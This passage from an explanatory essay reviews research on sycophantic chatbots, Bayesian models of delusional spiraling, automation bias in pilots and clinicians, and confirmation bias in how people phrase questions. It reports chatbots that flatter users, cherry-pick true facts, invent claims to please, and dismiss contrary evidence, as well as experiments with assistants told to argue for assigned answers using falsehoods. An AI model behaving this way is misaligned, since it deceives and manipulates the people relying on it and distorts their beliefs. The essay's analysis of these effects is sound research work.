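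Goldman used the example of a guru and his followers to suggest that agreement among people who merely copy each other adds no evidence. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions does not hold in general. He also says the formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. Settling this dispute is less necessary for chatbots, because researchers can measure how often models make errors together. They have found that chatbots are far from independent, but that their errors overlap less than they would if the models merely copied each other.

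An easy way to check whether an AI is echoing a user's view is to ask the opposite question in a new chat. Cheng and Reshidi describe two people who ask about intermittent fasting. One suggests that it is well supported, and the AI says the evidence is encouraging. The other calls it a fad, and the AI says they are right to be skeptical. Someone who tried both versions would see that the AI's agreement was worthless as evidence.

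Gorbett and colleagues use the same idea to find errors without an answer key. If a model marks as true both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, one of those answers must be wrong. But a model that marks only the false claim as true is consistent, so the check misses its error. Depending on the test, the check exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models' written answers had in common. Failing the check is therefore strong evidence against an answer, while passing it is only mild evidence in favour.

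### Examples that fit what the user already thinks

A chatbot can also support a belief by supplying examples, all of which may be true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider users who are perfect Bayesians and a chatbot that picks examples to fit whatever the user has just proposed. They conclude that individual users grow more confident, but the group gets no closer to the truth.

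Suppose 100 people are each 60% sure of a claim. The analysis assumes that people voice opinions in proportion to their confidence, so 60 of them tell the chatbot the claim is true and 40 say it is false. Suppose also that 80% of relevant examples support the claim if it is true, but only 20% do if it is false. The chatbot picks each person's example as if that person were right, whether or not they are. Of the 60, 48 receive an example that supports the claim and 12 receive one that contradicts it. Of the 40, 8 receive an example that supports the claim and 32 receive one that contradicts it.

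Everyone assumes their example came from the real world and applies Bayes' rule. The 56 people with supporting examples become 86% confident in the claim, and the other 44 drop to 27%. The average across all 100 stays at exactly 60% whether the claim is true or false. If the chatbot had drawn its examples from the real world and the claim were true, 80 people would have become 86% confident and the average would have risen to 74%.

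The general proof is short. Write p(h) for a person's belief in a hypothesis h before seeing the example d, and p(d|h) for the chance of that example if h is true. The average belief afterwards is the sum, over all possible examples, of

[p(d|h) × p(h) / p(d)] × p(d)

The part in brackets is Bayes' rule, where p(d) is how often users expect to see example d. The p(d) outside the brackets is how often the chatbot supplies it. The two are equal because the chatbot builds its examples from the users' own beliefs, so they cancel. This leaves p(d|h) × p(h). The probabilities of all the possible examples under h add up to one, so the total is p(h), the belief users started with.

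One round leaves some people less sure than before. After many rounds, though, nearly everyone becomes close to certain, because each change of mind affects which opinion they voice next, and so which examples they get. About 60 of the 100 would become convinced that the claim is true and about 40 that it is false, regardless of the facts.

The assumption about how people voice their opinions matters here. If all 100 people told the chatbot only which side they thought more likely, they would all say that the claim is true. The average would then rise to 74% even if the claim was false, so the change would still not be a response to anything in the world.

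Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people think of something narrower, such as "increases by 2", which a sequence like 8-10-12 also fits. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups.

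| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| No instruction, but told to be flattering | 11.8% | not stated |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instruction (the default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People with the default chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences, and became more confident. The gap is far too large to be chance, but it came from an exploratory comparison, and the most direct test of the theory was inconclusive. The researchers had predicted in advance that confirming sequences would lead to fewer discoveries than contradicting ones, but the difference between 8.4% and 14.1% was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). This is probably because a contradiction rules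 out only one guess. The sequence 2-8-14 disproves "increases by 2", but it also goes up in equal steps, so it can lead people to another wrong rule.

Dropout also differed between the groups: 16.1% of people in the random group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Those who left may well have been the ones who were stuck. If the same 16.1% also gave no final rule and are all counted as failures, the random group's success rate falls from 29.5% to about 25%, which is still four times the default group's rate. Dropout could distort the confidence figures more, because they include only the people who stayed to give a rating.

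Flattery also may not explain the default chatbot's poor result, since people whose chatbot was told to flatter them found the rule twice as often as those using the default. A language model given 2-4-6 and a guess of "increases by 2" may offer 8-10-12 simply because it is the most likely continuation, though the effect on the person trying to find the rule is the same.

### A hundred rounds with a flatterer

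Three rounds about even numbers do little harm. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, talked to a chatbot for weeks and came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, describe his case and cite a project that has documented almost 300 like it. They built a simulation to see whether flattery could produce false certainty in someone who reasons perfectly. The conversation concerns one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and each round has four steps:

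1. The user states an opinion, at random but in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. With a fixed probability, the chatbot flatters. It then reports whatever would most raise the user's confidence in the opinion they just stated, and makes it up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
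4. The user applies Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

The user starts out 50% sure of the falsehood, and each conversation lasts 100 rounds. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven rates of flattery, from 0 to 100%, and counted those in which the user became 99% sure of the falsehood at some point. Each fact has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so reaching 99% takes 12 more facts for the falsehood than against it.

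Without flattery, false certainty almost never occurred (a standard calculation puts the chance below 1%). When a tenth of replies were flattering, the rate was significantly higher, and it kept rising as flattery increased. When every reply was flattering, the rate reached one half, because the chatbot's reports then contained no information about the truth and the outcome depended on which opinion the user happened to voice first. A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also produced false certainty, but less often. Flattery does more damage because each report makes the user more likely to repeat the opinion that prompted it.

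Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was to let the chatbot state only true facts, which a company might attempt by making it cite sources. This lowered the rate of false certainty, but the rate still rose with flattery and was still significantly above the baseline when the chatbot flattered in a tenth of its replies. A truthful chatbot can still flatter because it can choose which facts to report. Suppose one headline today says a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and another says a child had a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. A chatbot flattering a worried parent can report only the allergic reaction. In the simulation, 40% of facts point the wrong way, so the chance that at least one of two does is 64%.

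The simulation used only two facts, a number the researchers chose for convenience. With five facts, the chance that at least one points the wrong way would be 92%. A chatbot that can search the web has thousands to choose from, so a rule against false statements would probably restrain it less than the simulation suggests.

The other remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot may flatter. The user doesn't know how often it flatters and at first considers every rate equally likely. They then estimate the rate from the conversation while also forming a view on vaccines. False certainty became much rarer. It stayed significantly above the baseline when the chatbot flattered between 10% and 50% of the time, and became less common at higher rates because constant flattery is easy to spot. A user who spots it learns little about vaccines, and their confidence stays near 50%.

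With both remedies together, users still did better than those who didn't suspect flattery. But they became certain of something false more often than informed users whose chatbot could make things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that flattery is harder to detect when the chatbot uses selected truths than when it invents claims.

For the informed user, a difference described as "significantly above the baseline" must still be very small. Someone who starts out 50% sure of a claim and has a correct picture of how the chatbot behaves can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1 conversation in 99, averaged over all the rates of flattery they thought possible. If it happened more often, their 99% would be overconfident on average, which can't be true of someone who updates by Bayes' rule. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining increases are sometimes small, but reply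 that a small rate matters when a billion people use chatbots.

The limit protects only people whose picture of the chatbot is correct, which excludes anyone who underestimates how often it flatters. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but carried on. Evidence also suggests that ordinary users discount flattery to some extent, though they are unlikely to do so as precisely as the simulated user.

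### Where the simulation is too simple

Every fact in the simulation carries the same weight, so the fiftieth alarming story about vaccines counts as much as the first. In reality, later stories often repeat earlier ones or rest on the same study. If each new supporting fact had nine-tenths of the force of the one before, measured by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, even an endless run of support would leave the user at about 98%, just short of the threshold. People who notice repetition therefore have some protection that the simulated user lacks, because the simulated user treats every report as new evidence.

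The length of the conversation matters too. A three-message exchange about refinancing is too short to collect 12 facts. Four supporting facts in a row would raise someone's confidence from 50% to about 84%. That is far from a delusion, but it could easily decide whether they refinance.

The simulated user also learns nothing from anyone else, such as a doctor or a newspaper. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), which extends this line of modelling, finds that outside evidence can pull a user back from a false belief if it is strong enough. It has to be stronger the later it comes. If a borrower is 60% sure, one "no" with a likelihood ratio of a quarter brings them down to 27%. If they are already 99% sure, the same answer brings them down only to 96%, and it would take four such answers from independent sources to bring them down to 28%.

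Outside evidence also helps less if the person takes it back to the chatbot for an opinion. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations of this kind and found that chatbots sometimes dismissed contrary evidence that users brought to them. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots also told users that they or their ideas were very significant. The conversations had gone badly wrong, so the percentage is weak evidence about ordinary use.

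Finally, the question has only two possible answers, and the user considers both from the start. Real questions are often more like Wason's puzzle, where many people never think of the right answer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to refinance now or next year may get good arguments about timing but never hear that they could ask their current lender for a lower rate.

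## Automation bias

An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it. For example, the chatbot might list three ways to cut the payments but leave out a lower rate that the borrower's current lender has offered in an unopened letter. A borrower who takes the list as complete and ignores the letter makes this error. An error of commission is following wrong advice when other information at hand contradicts it, such as typing the chatbot's 6.69% into a spreadsheet while Freddie Mac's page, open in the next tab, gives 6.19%.

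Both errors can result from automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability and the other evidence warrant.

### From cockpits to clinics

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s, largely by studying pilots. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early experiment with a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist instructed pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so, although their instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

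Computer aids have caused the same problem in medicine. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a much larger effect from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

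Automation bias has two main explanations. Mosier and Skitka thought that people use a machine's output as a shortcut, to save the effort of looking for information themselves. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed it to people trusting the system more than it deserves. The first explanation suggests giving people a reason to look for information themselves, while the second suggests teaching them how often the machine is wrong.

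Parasuraman and Manzey also discuss complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly and notice fewer of its malfunctions than they would if they did the job by hand. A complacent pilot may land safely every time if nothing malfunctions. Automation bias shows in the decision itself, and it can affect someone who monitors carefully, sees the contrary reading and follows the machine anyway.

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a program's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even though it does better than they do. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues documented this in 2015. One group of people can show both tendencies. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, a 2026 study, compared physicians' trust in AI systems with the systems' accuracy. With one system, physicians trusted a wrong output in 67 cases and distrusted a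 right one in 37.

### When the tool is usually right

Suppose a doctor has a tool that says whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and it is right 95% of the time whichever answer it gives. The tool says there is no fracture, the doctor sends the patient home, and the tool turns out to be wrong. Was that automation bias?

The bad outcome doesn't settle the question, because a doctor who gives the tool exactly the weight it deserves will still sometimes follow it into a mistake. Nor is it enough that the doctor disagreed at first. Suppose the doctor alone is right 80% of the time, and the two make unrelated errors. Out of 100 patients, they will disagree about 23. The tool will be right about 19 of those and the doctor about 4, so a doctor with nothing else to go on does best by giving way every time. (The measure of self-reliance described earlier would count those four patients against the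 doctor.)

The answer changes if the doctor knows something specific. Suppose the patient is a small child, and the doctor knows that the tool is right on only 60% of small children's X-rays. If the doctor is still right on 80% of them, the doctor will be right in about 73% of disagreements. Or suppose the doctor has found a physical sign that is 50 times as likely with a fracture as without one. The tool's answer makes the odds 19 to 1 against a fracture, but the sign changes them to 50 to 19 in favour, a probability of about 72%, so sending the patient home would be an error of commission.

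Bias is harder to judge when the doctor never looked for the sign because the tool had already given an answer. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if someone with the right training could have recognised it with proper effort, unless design or workload made it impractical to find. By that standard, the doctor was biased if the examination would have taken a minute and the doctor had a minute to spare. Spending a minute on each of 20 patients is worthwhile to catch the one wrong answer expected among them.

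When a tool is rarely wrong, ignoring it can cause more mistakes than following it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with an AI tool whose errors occurred naturally. The tool's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. The pathologists confirmed a right diagnosis in 4,327 readings and changed a wrong one to a right one in 477. In the other 460, they apparently reached a wrong diagnosis. The tool was wrong in at most 120 of those, so it was right in at least 340.

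### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Errors that rare are hard to study, so researchers usually plant them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences led in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

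Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, it scored about 28 points lower on the other three.

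Not all of that loss was automation bias. The trial compared physicians given good advice with physicians given bad advice, so those who ignored the bad advice would still have lacked the help the other group got. Separating the two effects would have required a third group working without ChatGPT. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial also can't show whether it helped.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, included people working without AI. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in all, used seven short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Hidden instructions made a chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short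 explanation each time.

In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80%. The second figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. A fairer measure is how accurate people were with and without access to it:

| Access to the chatbot | Right answers |
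|---|---|
| None | 45.8% |
| Available, and right on this problem | 71.0% |
| Available, but wrong on this problem | 31.5% |

People with access to the chatbot were also more confident (77% compared with 65%), even though about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with using a tool for a limited task, such as doing a sum on a calculator. The results fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because someone who examined a wrong answer and missed the mistake would also have followed it.

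In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per problem. They followed wrong advice about as often as people without a limit (72% versus 75%). This is mild evidence against the idea that people defer mainly to save effort, since a time limit makes independent thinking harder.

In the experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 25 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14 points when the chatbot was wrong. If people treated a better or worse chatbot the same way, access would raise their overall accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. Current chatbots are right far more often than that on many everyday questions, so someone who defers to one will usually gain. But people in the experiment were no less confident on average when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

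Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used an AI that was almost always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that few people were likely to have written about online. They used a model called Step 3.5 Flash, which got nearly all of the questions wrong. (Several leading models were often right on most of them.)

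In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the versions with no money at stake, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for people without it.

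The fall in right answers is better evidence of bias than the disappearance of "I don't know". Guessing carried no penalty in these versions, so people had little reason to say "I don't know" once the AI had given them an answer. But if they had used the AI only to fill gaps in their memory, they would have got as many answers right as people without it. Because they got fewer right, some must have given up right answers that they knew or could have worked out. No one has tested whether "I don't know" would become as rare with an AI that is usually right. If it did, less would be lost, because most of the answers replacing it would be right.

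In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested in four experiments whether people learn to distrust an assistant that keeps misleading them. In the first three, students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant told to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer, using false information if necessary. Depending on the group, the assistant was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often students then switched to its answer.

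| Student's own answer to the fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure, and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Sure, and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, meaning that students weren't told the correct answer, the assistant's record made no reliable difference (the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance). Students had some sense of when the assistant was wrong. In the third experiment, when there was no feedback and the assistant disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But rejecting some of its claims did not make them more cautious on the fifth question.

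An ordinary chatbot is not instructed to defend an assigned answer, and it would rarely be wrong four times in a row. The lack of feedback is more realistic, because people rarely learn promptly whether advice about a career or a quarrel was right.

Some of this effect is ordinary persuasion, which isn't unique to machines. In the fourth experiment, people ended up agreeing with human advisers in 65% of conversations and with AI in 83%. Nobody told them which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those talking to the AI guessed correctly. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', which may explain part of the difference.

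The way advice is labelled can also affect whether people follow it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which players had to decide whether to cooperate with a stranger. Among players who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

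### Whether deference is a moral failing

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that automation bias can be morally wrong as well as inaccurate. They distinguish a weak form, in which people fail to consult available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they consider the evidence and follow the machine anyway. They regard the weak form as negligence when a mistake could seriously harm someone. The doctor who skipped a one-minute examination would be an example.

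Jovchevski and colleagues raise two further objections to the strong form. The first is that it interferes with autonomy, which on one view requires people to act on beliefs that are their own and do not openly conflict. A loan officer who thinks an applicant is creditworthy, but refuses the loan because of a "high risk" computer score, may not meet that requirement. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that this argument covers only some cases, and put more weight on the claim that excessive trust in machines weakens people's sense that they are entitled to decide. The second objection is that people making high-stakes decisions have a duty to exercise human judgement, and deferring to the machine interferes with that duty.

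One objection is that the loan officer may have changed their mind. Someone who is unsure of their own view and has seen the system do well has a reason to defer, so their belief and action don't conflict, and perhaps there is no bias. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust should match what the system can do, which doesn't depend on how confident the person is in themselves. In their example, the officer is unsure but knows that the system learned from data with too few gig workers, and the applicant has an unusual but legitimate pattern of income. Deferring to the score is then biased, even if the officer feels very unsure.

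This reply works for the loan officer because the officer knows of a specific weakness in the system. It works less well for another of their examples, an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, both alone and with AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI figure that contradicted their own. The change improved accuracy 29 times and reduced it 38 times, and Jovchevski and colleagues classify those 38 as strong automation bias. But they give no reason to think the experts could have told the harmful changes from the helpful ones in advance. Calling only the harmful changes biased therefore relies on hindsight, and a split of 38 to 29 could easily arise by chance.

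Jovchevski and colleagues agree that deferring to a system can be rational when it reliably outperforms people at something they can't check in a reasonable time. A patient might also ask whom a doctor's duty to exercise judgement serves if doing so makes the diagnosis less accurate. The duty is easier to defend if it requires doctors to look at the evidence and act on specific reasons for doubt, but not to favour their own opinion over that of a system with a better record.

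### What reduces over-reliance

Warnings somewhat reduce people's tendency to follow an AI's mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people classify tissue images for a fictitious disease by whether dark or light cells were more common, with suggestions from an AI designed to make systematic errors. In the first experiment, with 175 participants, some people read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements are equivalent, but people who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer wrong suggestions. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias made people less likely to copy the AI's bias when they later classified 25 images on their own.

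In the third experiment, people who had the AI and a warning about it still made more errors than people who worked without the AI. When people can do a task well unaided, withholding a biased AI is evidently better than warning them about it, but that isn't an option when they need the help. Warnings may also make people less likely to accept good advice. Vicente and Matute cite research by Kim and Song in which people were less likely to accept the AI's recommendations if they were told anything about its accuracy, however it was phrased, than if they were told nothing.

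Paying people to be accurate has a modest effect. In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues offered some participants 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for "I don't know". In the first experiment to repeat this rule before every question, people with money at stake asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for people without. They answered 16% of the questions correctly instead of 11%, and declined to answer 8% instead of 2%. They would still have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people who had the same payment rule but no AI.

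Shaw and Nave had more success in their third experiment, which combined payment for right answers with immediate feedback on each problem. People rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time instead of 20%. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% compared with 88%), so they had become better at telling the two apart. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two incentives, but feedback probably accounted for much of the improvement, because money alone had little effect in the film experiments and feedback greatly changed the students' reliance in the study by Jones and colleagues. Feedback is harder to provide outside a laboratory. A borrower already has thousands of dollars at stake, but may not find out for years whether refinancing was a good idea.

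People who decide before seeing the advice at least notice when the machine disagrees with them, but they may still abandon a right answer. Jones and colleagues' students had all answered first. In the third experiment, they began the fifth question with a right answer and 95% confidence, yet 42% of those who discussed it with the assistant abandoned that answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first and as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, so AI can still help when people consult it second. Using it this way takes longer, however, and people may cling to their first answer. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, participants who had already answered accepted correct advice that contradicted them only about 30% of the time.

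Explanations do not reliably prevent automation bias. *AI Consilium* also cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The format of the answer can also matter. In an experiment described in *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 radiologists each reviewed 20 patient cases with help from a language model. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

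Jovchevski and colleagues propose features that add friction by prompting users to reflect or giving them reasons to doubt a recommendation. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases and access to ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test. For each recommendation, this group saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, based on the average of three other language models' ratings. The group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

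This remedy requires three more models to assess every answer. It would also probably be less effective in practice than in the trial. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations themselves, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same mistakes. When a chatbot makes its own mistake, other models often make it too, so the light may be green even though the answer is wrong.

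## Confirmation bias in what people ask

A borrower who checks every figure a chatbot gives can still end up with a one-sided answer because they asked about only one side. For example, a borrower who asks "What are the advantages of refinancing now?" will get a list of advantages. Even if all of them are true, checking them won't reveal the disadvantages.

People are more likely to ask such a question if they already favour refinancing. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret or remember evidence in ways that support what one already believes.

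### Search, interpretation and memory

In *Confirmation Bias* (1998), the psychologist Raymond Nickerson reviewed decades of experiments and reported that people tend to look for information that would support their view and avoid information that might count against it. In experiments by Deanna Kuhn, children and young adults also interpreted identical evidence differently depending on whether they favoured the theory it concerned. When she later asked them to recall the evidence, they tended to remember it as fitting their theories better than it had.

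All of this can happen with a single conversation about a mortgage. A borrower asks a chatbot only about the savings from refinancing. The chatbot replies that refinancing is worthwhile for people who will stay for several years, and the borrower takes this as encouragement despite planning to sell in two years. A month later, the borrower remembers only that the chatbot recommended refinancing.

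In *Confirmation bias in search*, Stafford uses "confirmation bias" only for the search for evidence and calls the dismissal of contrary evidence "biased assimilation". The distinction is useful because a better question can fix a one-sided search but can't make the person asking read the answer fairly.

Nickerson also mostly excludes deliberate one-sidedness from confirmation bias. A defence lawyer who gathers only the evidence that helps the client does so knowingly, as does a student who asks a chatbot for debating points. The term usually refers to building a one-sided case without noticing, though Nickerson admits the line is hard to draw.

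Motivated reasoning is a related idea, in which wanting a conclusion to be true affects how a person reasons about it. Confirmation bias doesn't require that wish. A borrower who dreads the paperwork may reluctantly believe that refinancing is sensible and still ask only about its benefits. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argues that people who want a particular conclusion can't simply adopt it. They try to build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and give up the conclusion if they can't. The process feels objective because they don't notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind.

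People can give weight to a well-founded belief without being biased. If a chatbot tells a pharmacist that the usual dose of a common painkiller is ten times what the pharmacist has dispensed for years, the pharmacist should suspect the chatbot. In Bayes' rule, earlier evidence sets the starting odds, so a belief with strong evidence behind it should be hard to shift. The mistake is to count the belief twice by discounting new evidence only because it is unwelcome. Suppose a borrower is 60% sure that refinancing will save money. One good source says it will, with a likelihood ratio of 4, and another says it won't, with a ratio of 1/4. The two cancel out, so the borrower should still be 60% sure. A borrower who treats the second ratio as 1/2 will end up 75% sure.

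### When testing positive cases makes sense

Much of what psychologists call confirmation bias may be a reasonable habit that sometimes goes wrong. People test an idea by looking at cases where they expect it to hold, which Klayman and Ha (1987) call a "positive test strategy" in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*.

Their main example is Wason's puzzle about the numbers 2-4-6. In the original version, people proposed sequences, and the experimenter said whether each one fitted the rule, which was that the numbers increase. Someone who guesses "increases by 2" and tries 6-8-10 and then 20-22-24 will hear yes every time. Only a sequence that breaks their guessed rule, such as 2-4-7, can show them that the guess is too narrow.

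If the guess is too broad, however, only positive tests can expose the mistake. Suppose the rule is "consecutive even numbers" and the guess is still "increases by 2". The sequence 1-3-5 fits the guess but gets a no, which shows that the guess is wrong. Sequences that break the guess can't show this, because they all break the real rule too.

Batista and Griffiths note that positive testing is close to the best possible strategy when what a person is looking for is relatively rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 emails are scams, and a person's rule for spotting them picks out 50 emails, of which 25 are scams. The rule misclassifies half of the emails it picks out and roughly 2.6% of the other 950, which include the 25 scams it missed. The person is therefore about 19 times as likely to find a fault in the rule by checking an email it picked out as by checking one it didn't.

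Asking a chatbot what benefits refinancing would bring is fine if the reply could be disappointing, but it rarely will be. A chatbot can list benefits for almost anyone, including people who would lose money by refinancing, so the likelihood ratio of such a list is close to 1. Nickerson describes the general error as considering how well the evidence fits one's belief but not how well it fits the alternatives.

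### Narrow questions and broad ones

The wording of a question can favour one side without stating an opinion. The table shows leading and neutral questions about the same subject.

| Leads one way | Leads the other way | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| "Caffeine health benefits" | "Caffeine health risks" | "Caffeine health benefits and risks" |
| "Nuclear energy is good" | "Nuclear energy is bad" | "Nuclear energy pros and cons" |
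| "Rates are down, so shouldn't I refinance?" | "Isn't refinancing just a way for lenders to collect fees?" | "What would decide whether refinancing is worth it for me?" |

The search terms in the first two rows come from *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025), which reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. The studies used Google, ChatGPT, Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing and the researchers' own tools.

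In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine, crime rates and bitcoin, then wrote search terms to learn more. An assistant who didn't know the study's purpose judged which terms leaned to one side. The share of one-sided terms ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of the coronavirus. The terms tended to lean towards what the person already believed, but the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24. When people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34.

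Most people wrote fairly neutral search terms, and few of those who didn't were knowingly trying to prove themselves right. In the studies that asked, only 5% to 11% of participants said they had searched to confirm a belief, and the effects remained when the researchers excluded them. A question to a chatbot is usually longer than a search term, which leaves more room for the person's opinion.

To measure how the wording of a search affects beliefs, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people opposite search terms. After searching Google, people given opposite terms differed in their beliefs on all six topics, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. The search results caused this difference rather than the terms themselves, since the beliefs of 251 other people didn't differ when they saw identical results presented as coming from different caffeine searches.

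The ChatGPT study used the same method. The researchers showed 774 people a reply from ChatGPT-3.5 to one of two opposite phrases. On gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, the two groups ended up about half a standard deviation apart, even though the replies acknowledged the other side. (The published figure for caffeine, 0.1, is probably a misprint, because the paper reports the difference as statistically significant, and one that small could not be in a sample of this size.) The gap was much smaller than with Google on nuclear energy, but larger on crime. ChatGPT-3.5 is long out of date, and participants were reading replies to phrases they hadn't written. Some newer tools rewrite a leading question before answering it. The AI-assisted Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", but not consistently, and the effect reappeared when the researchers tested Bing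 on caffeine.

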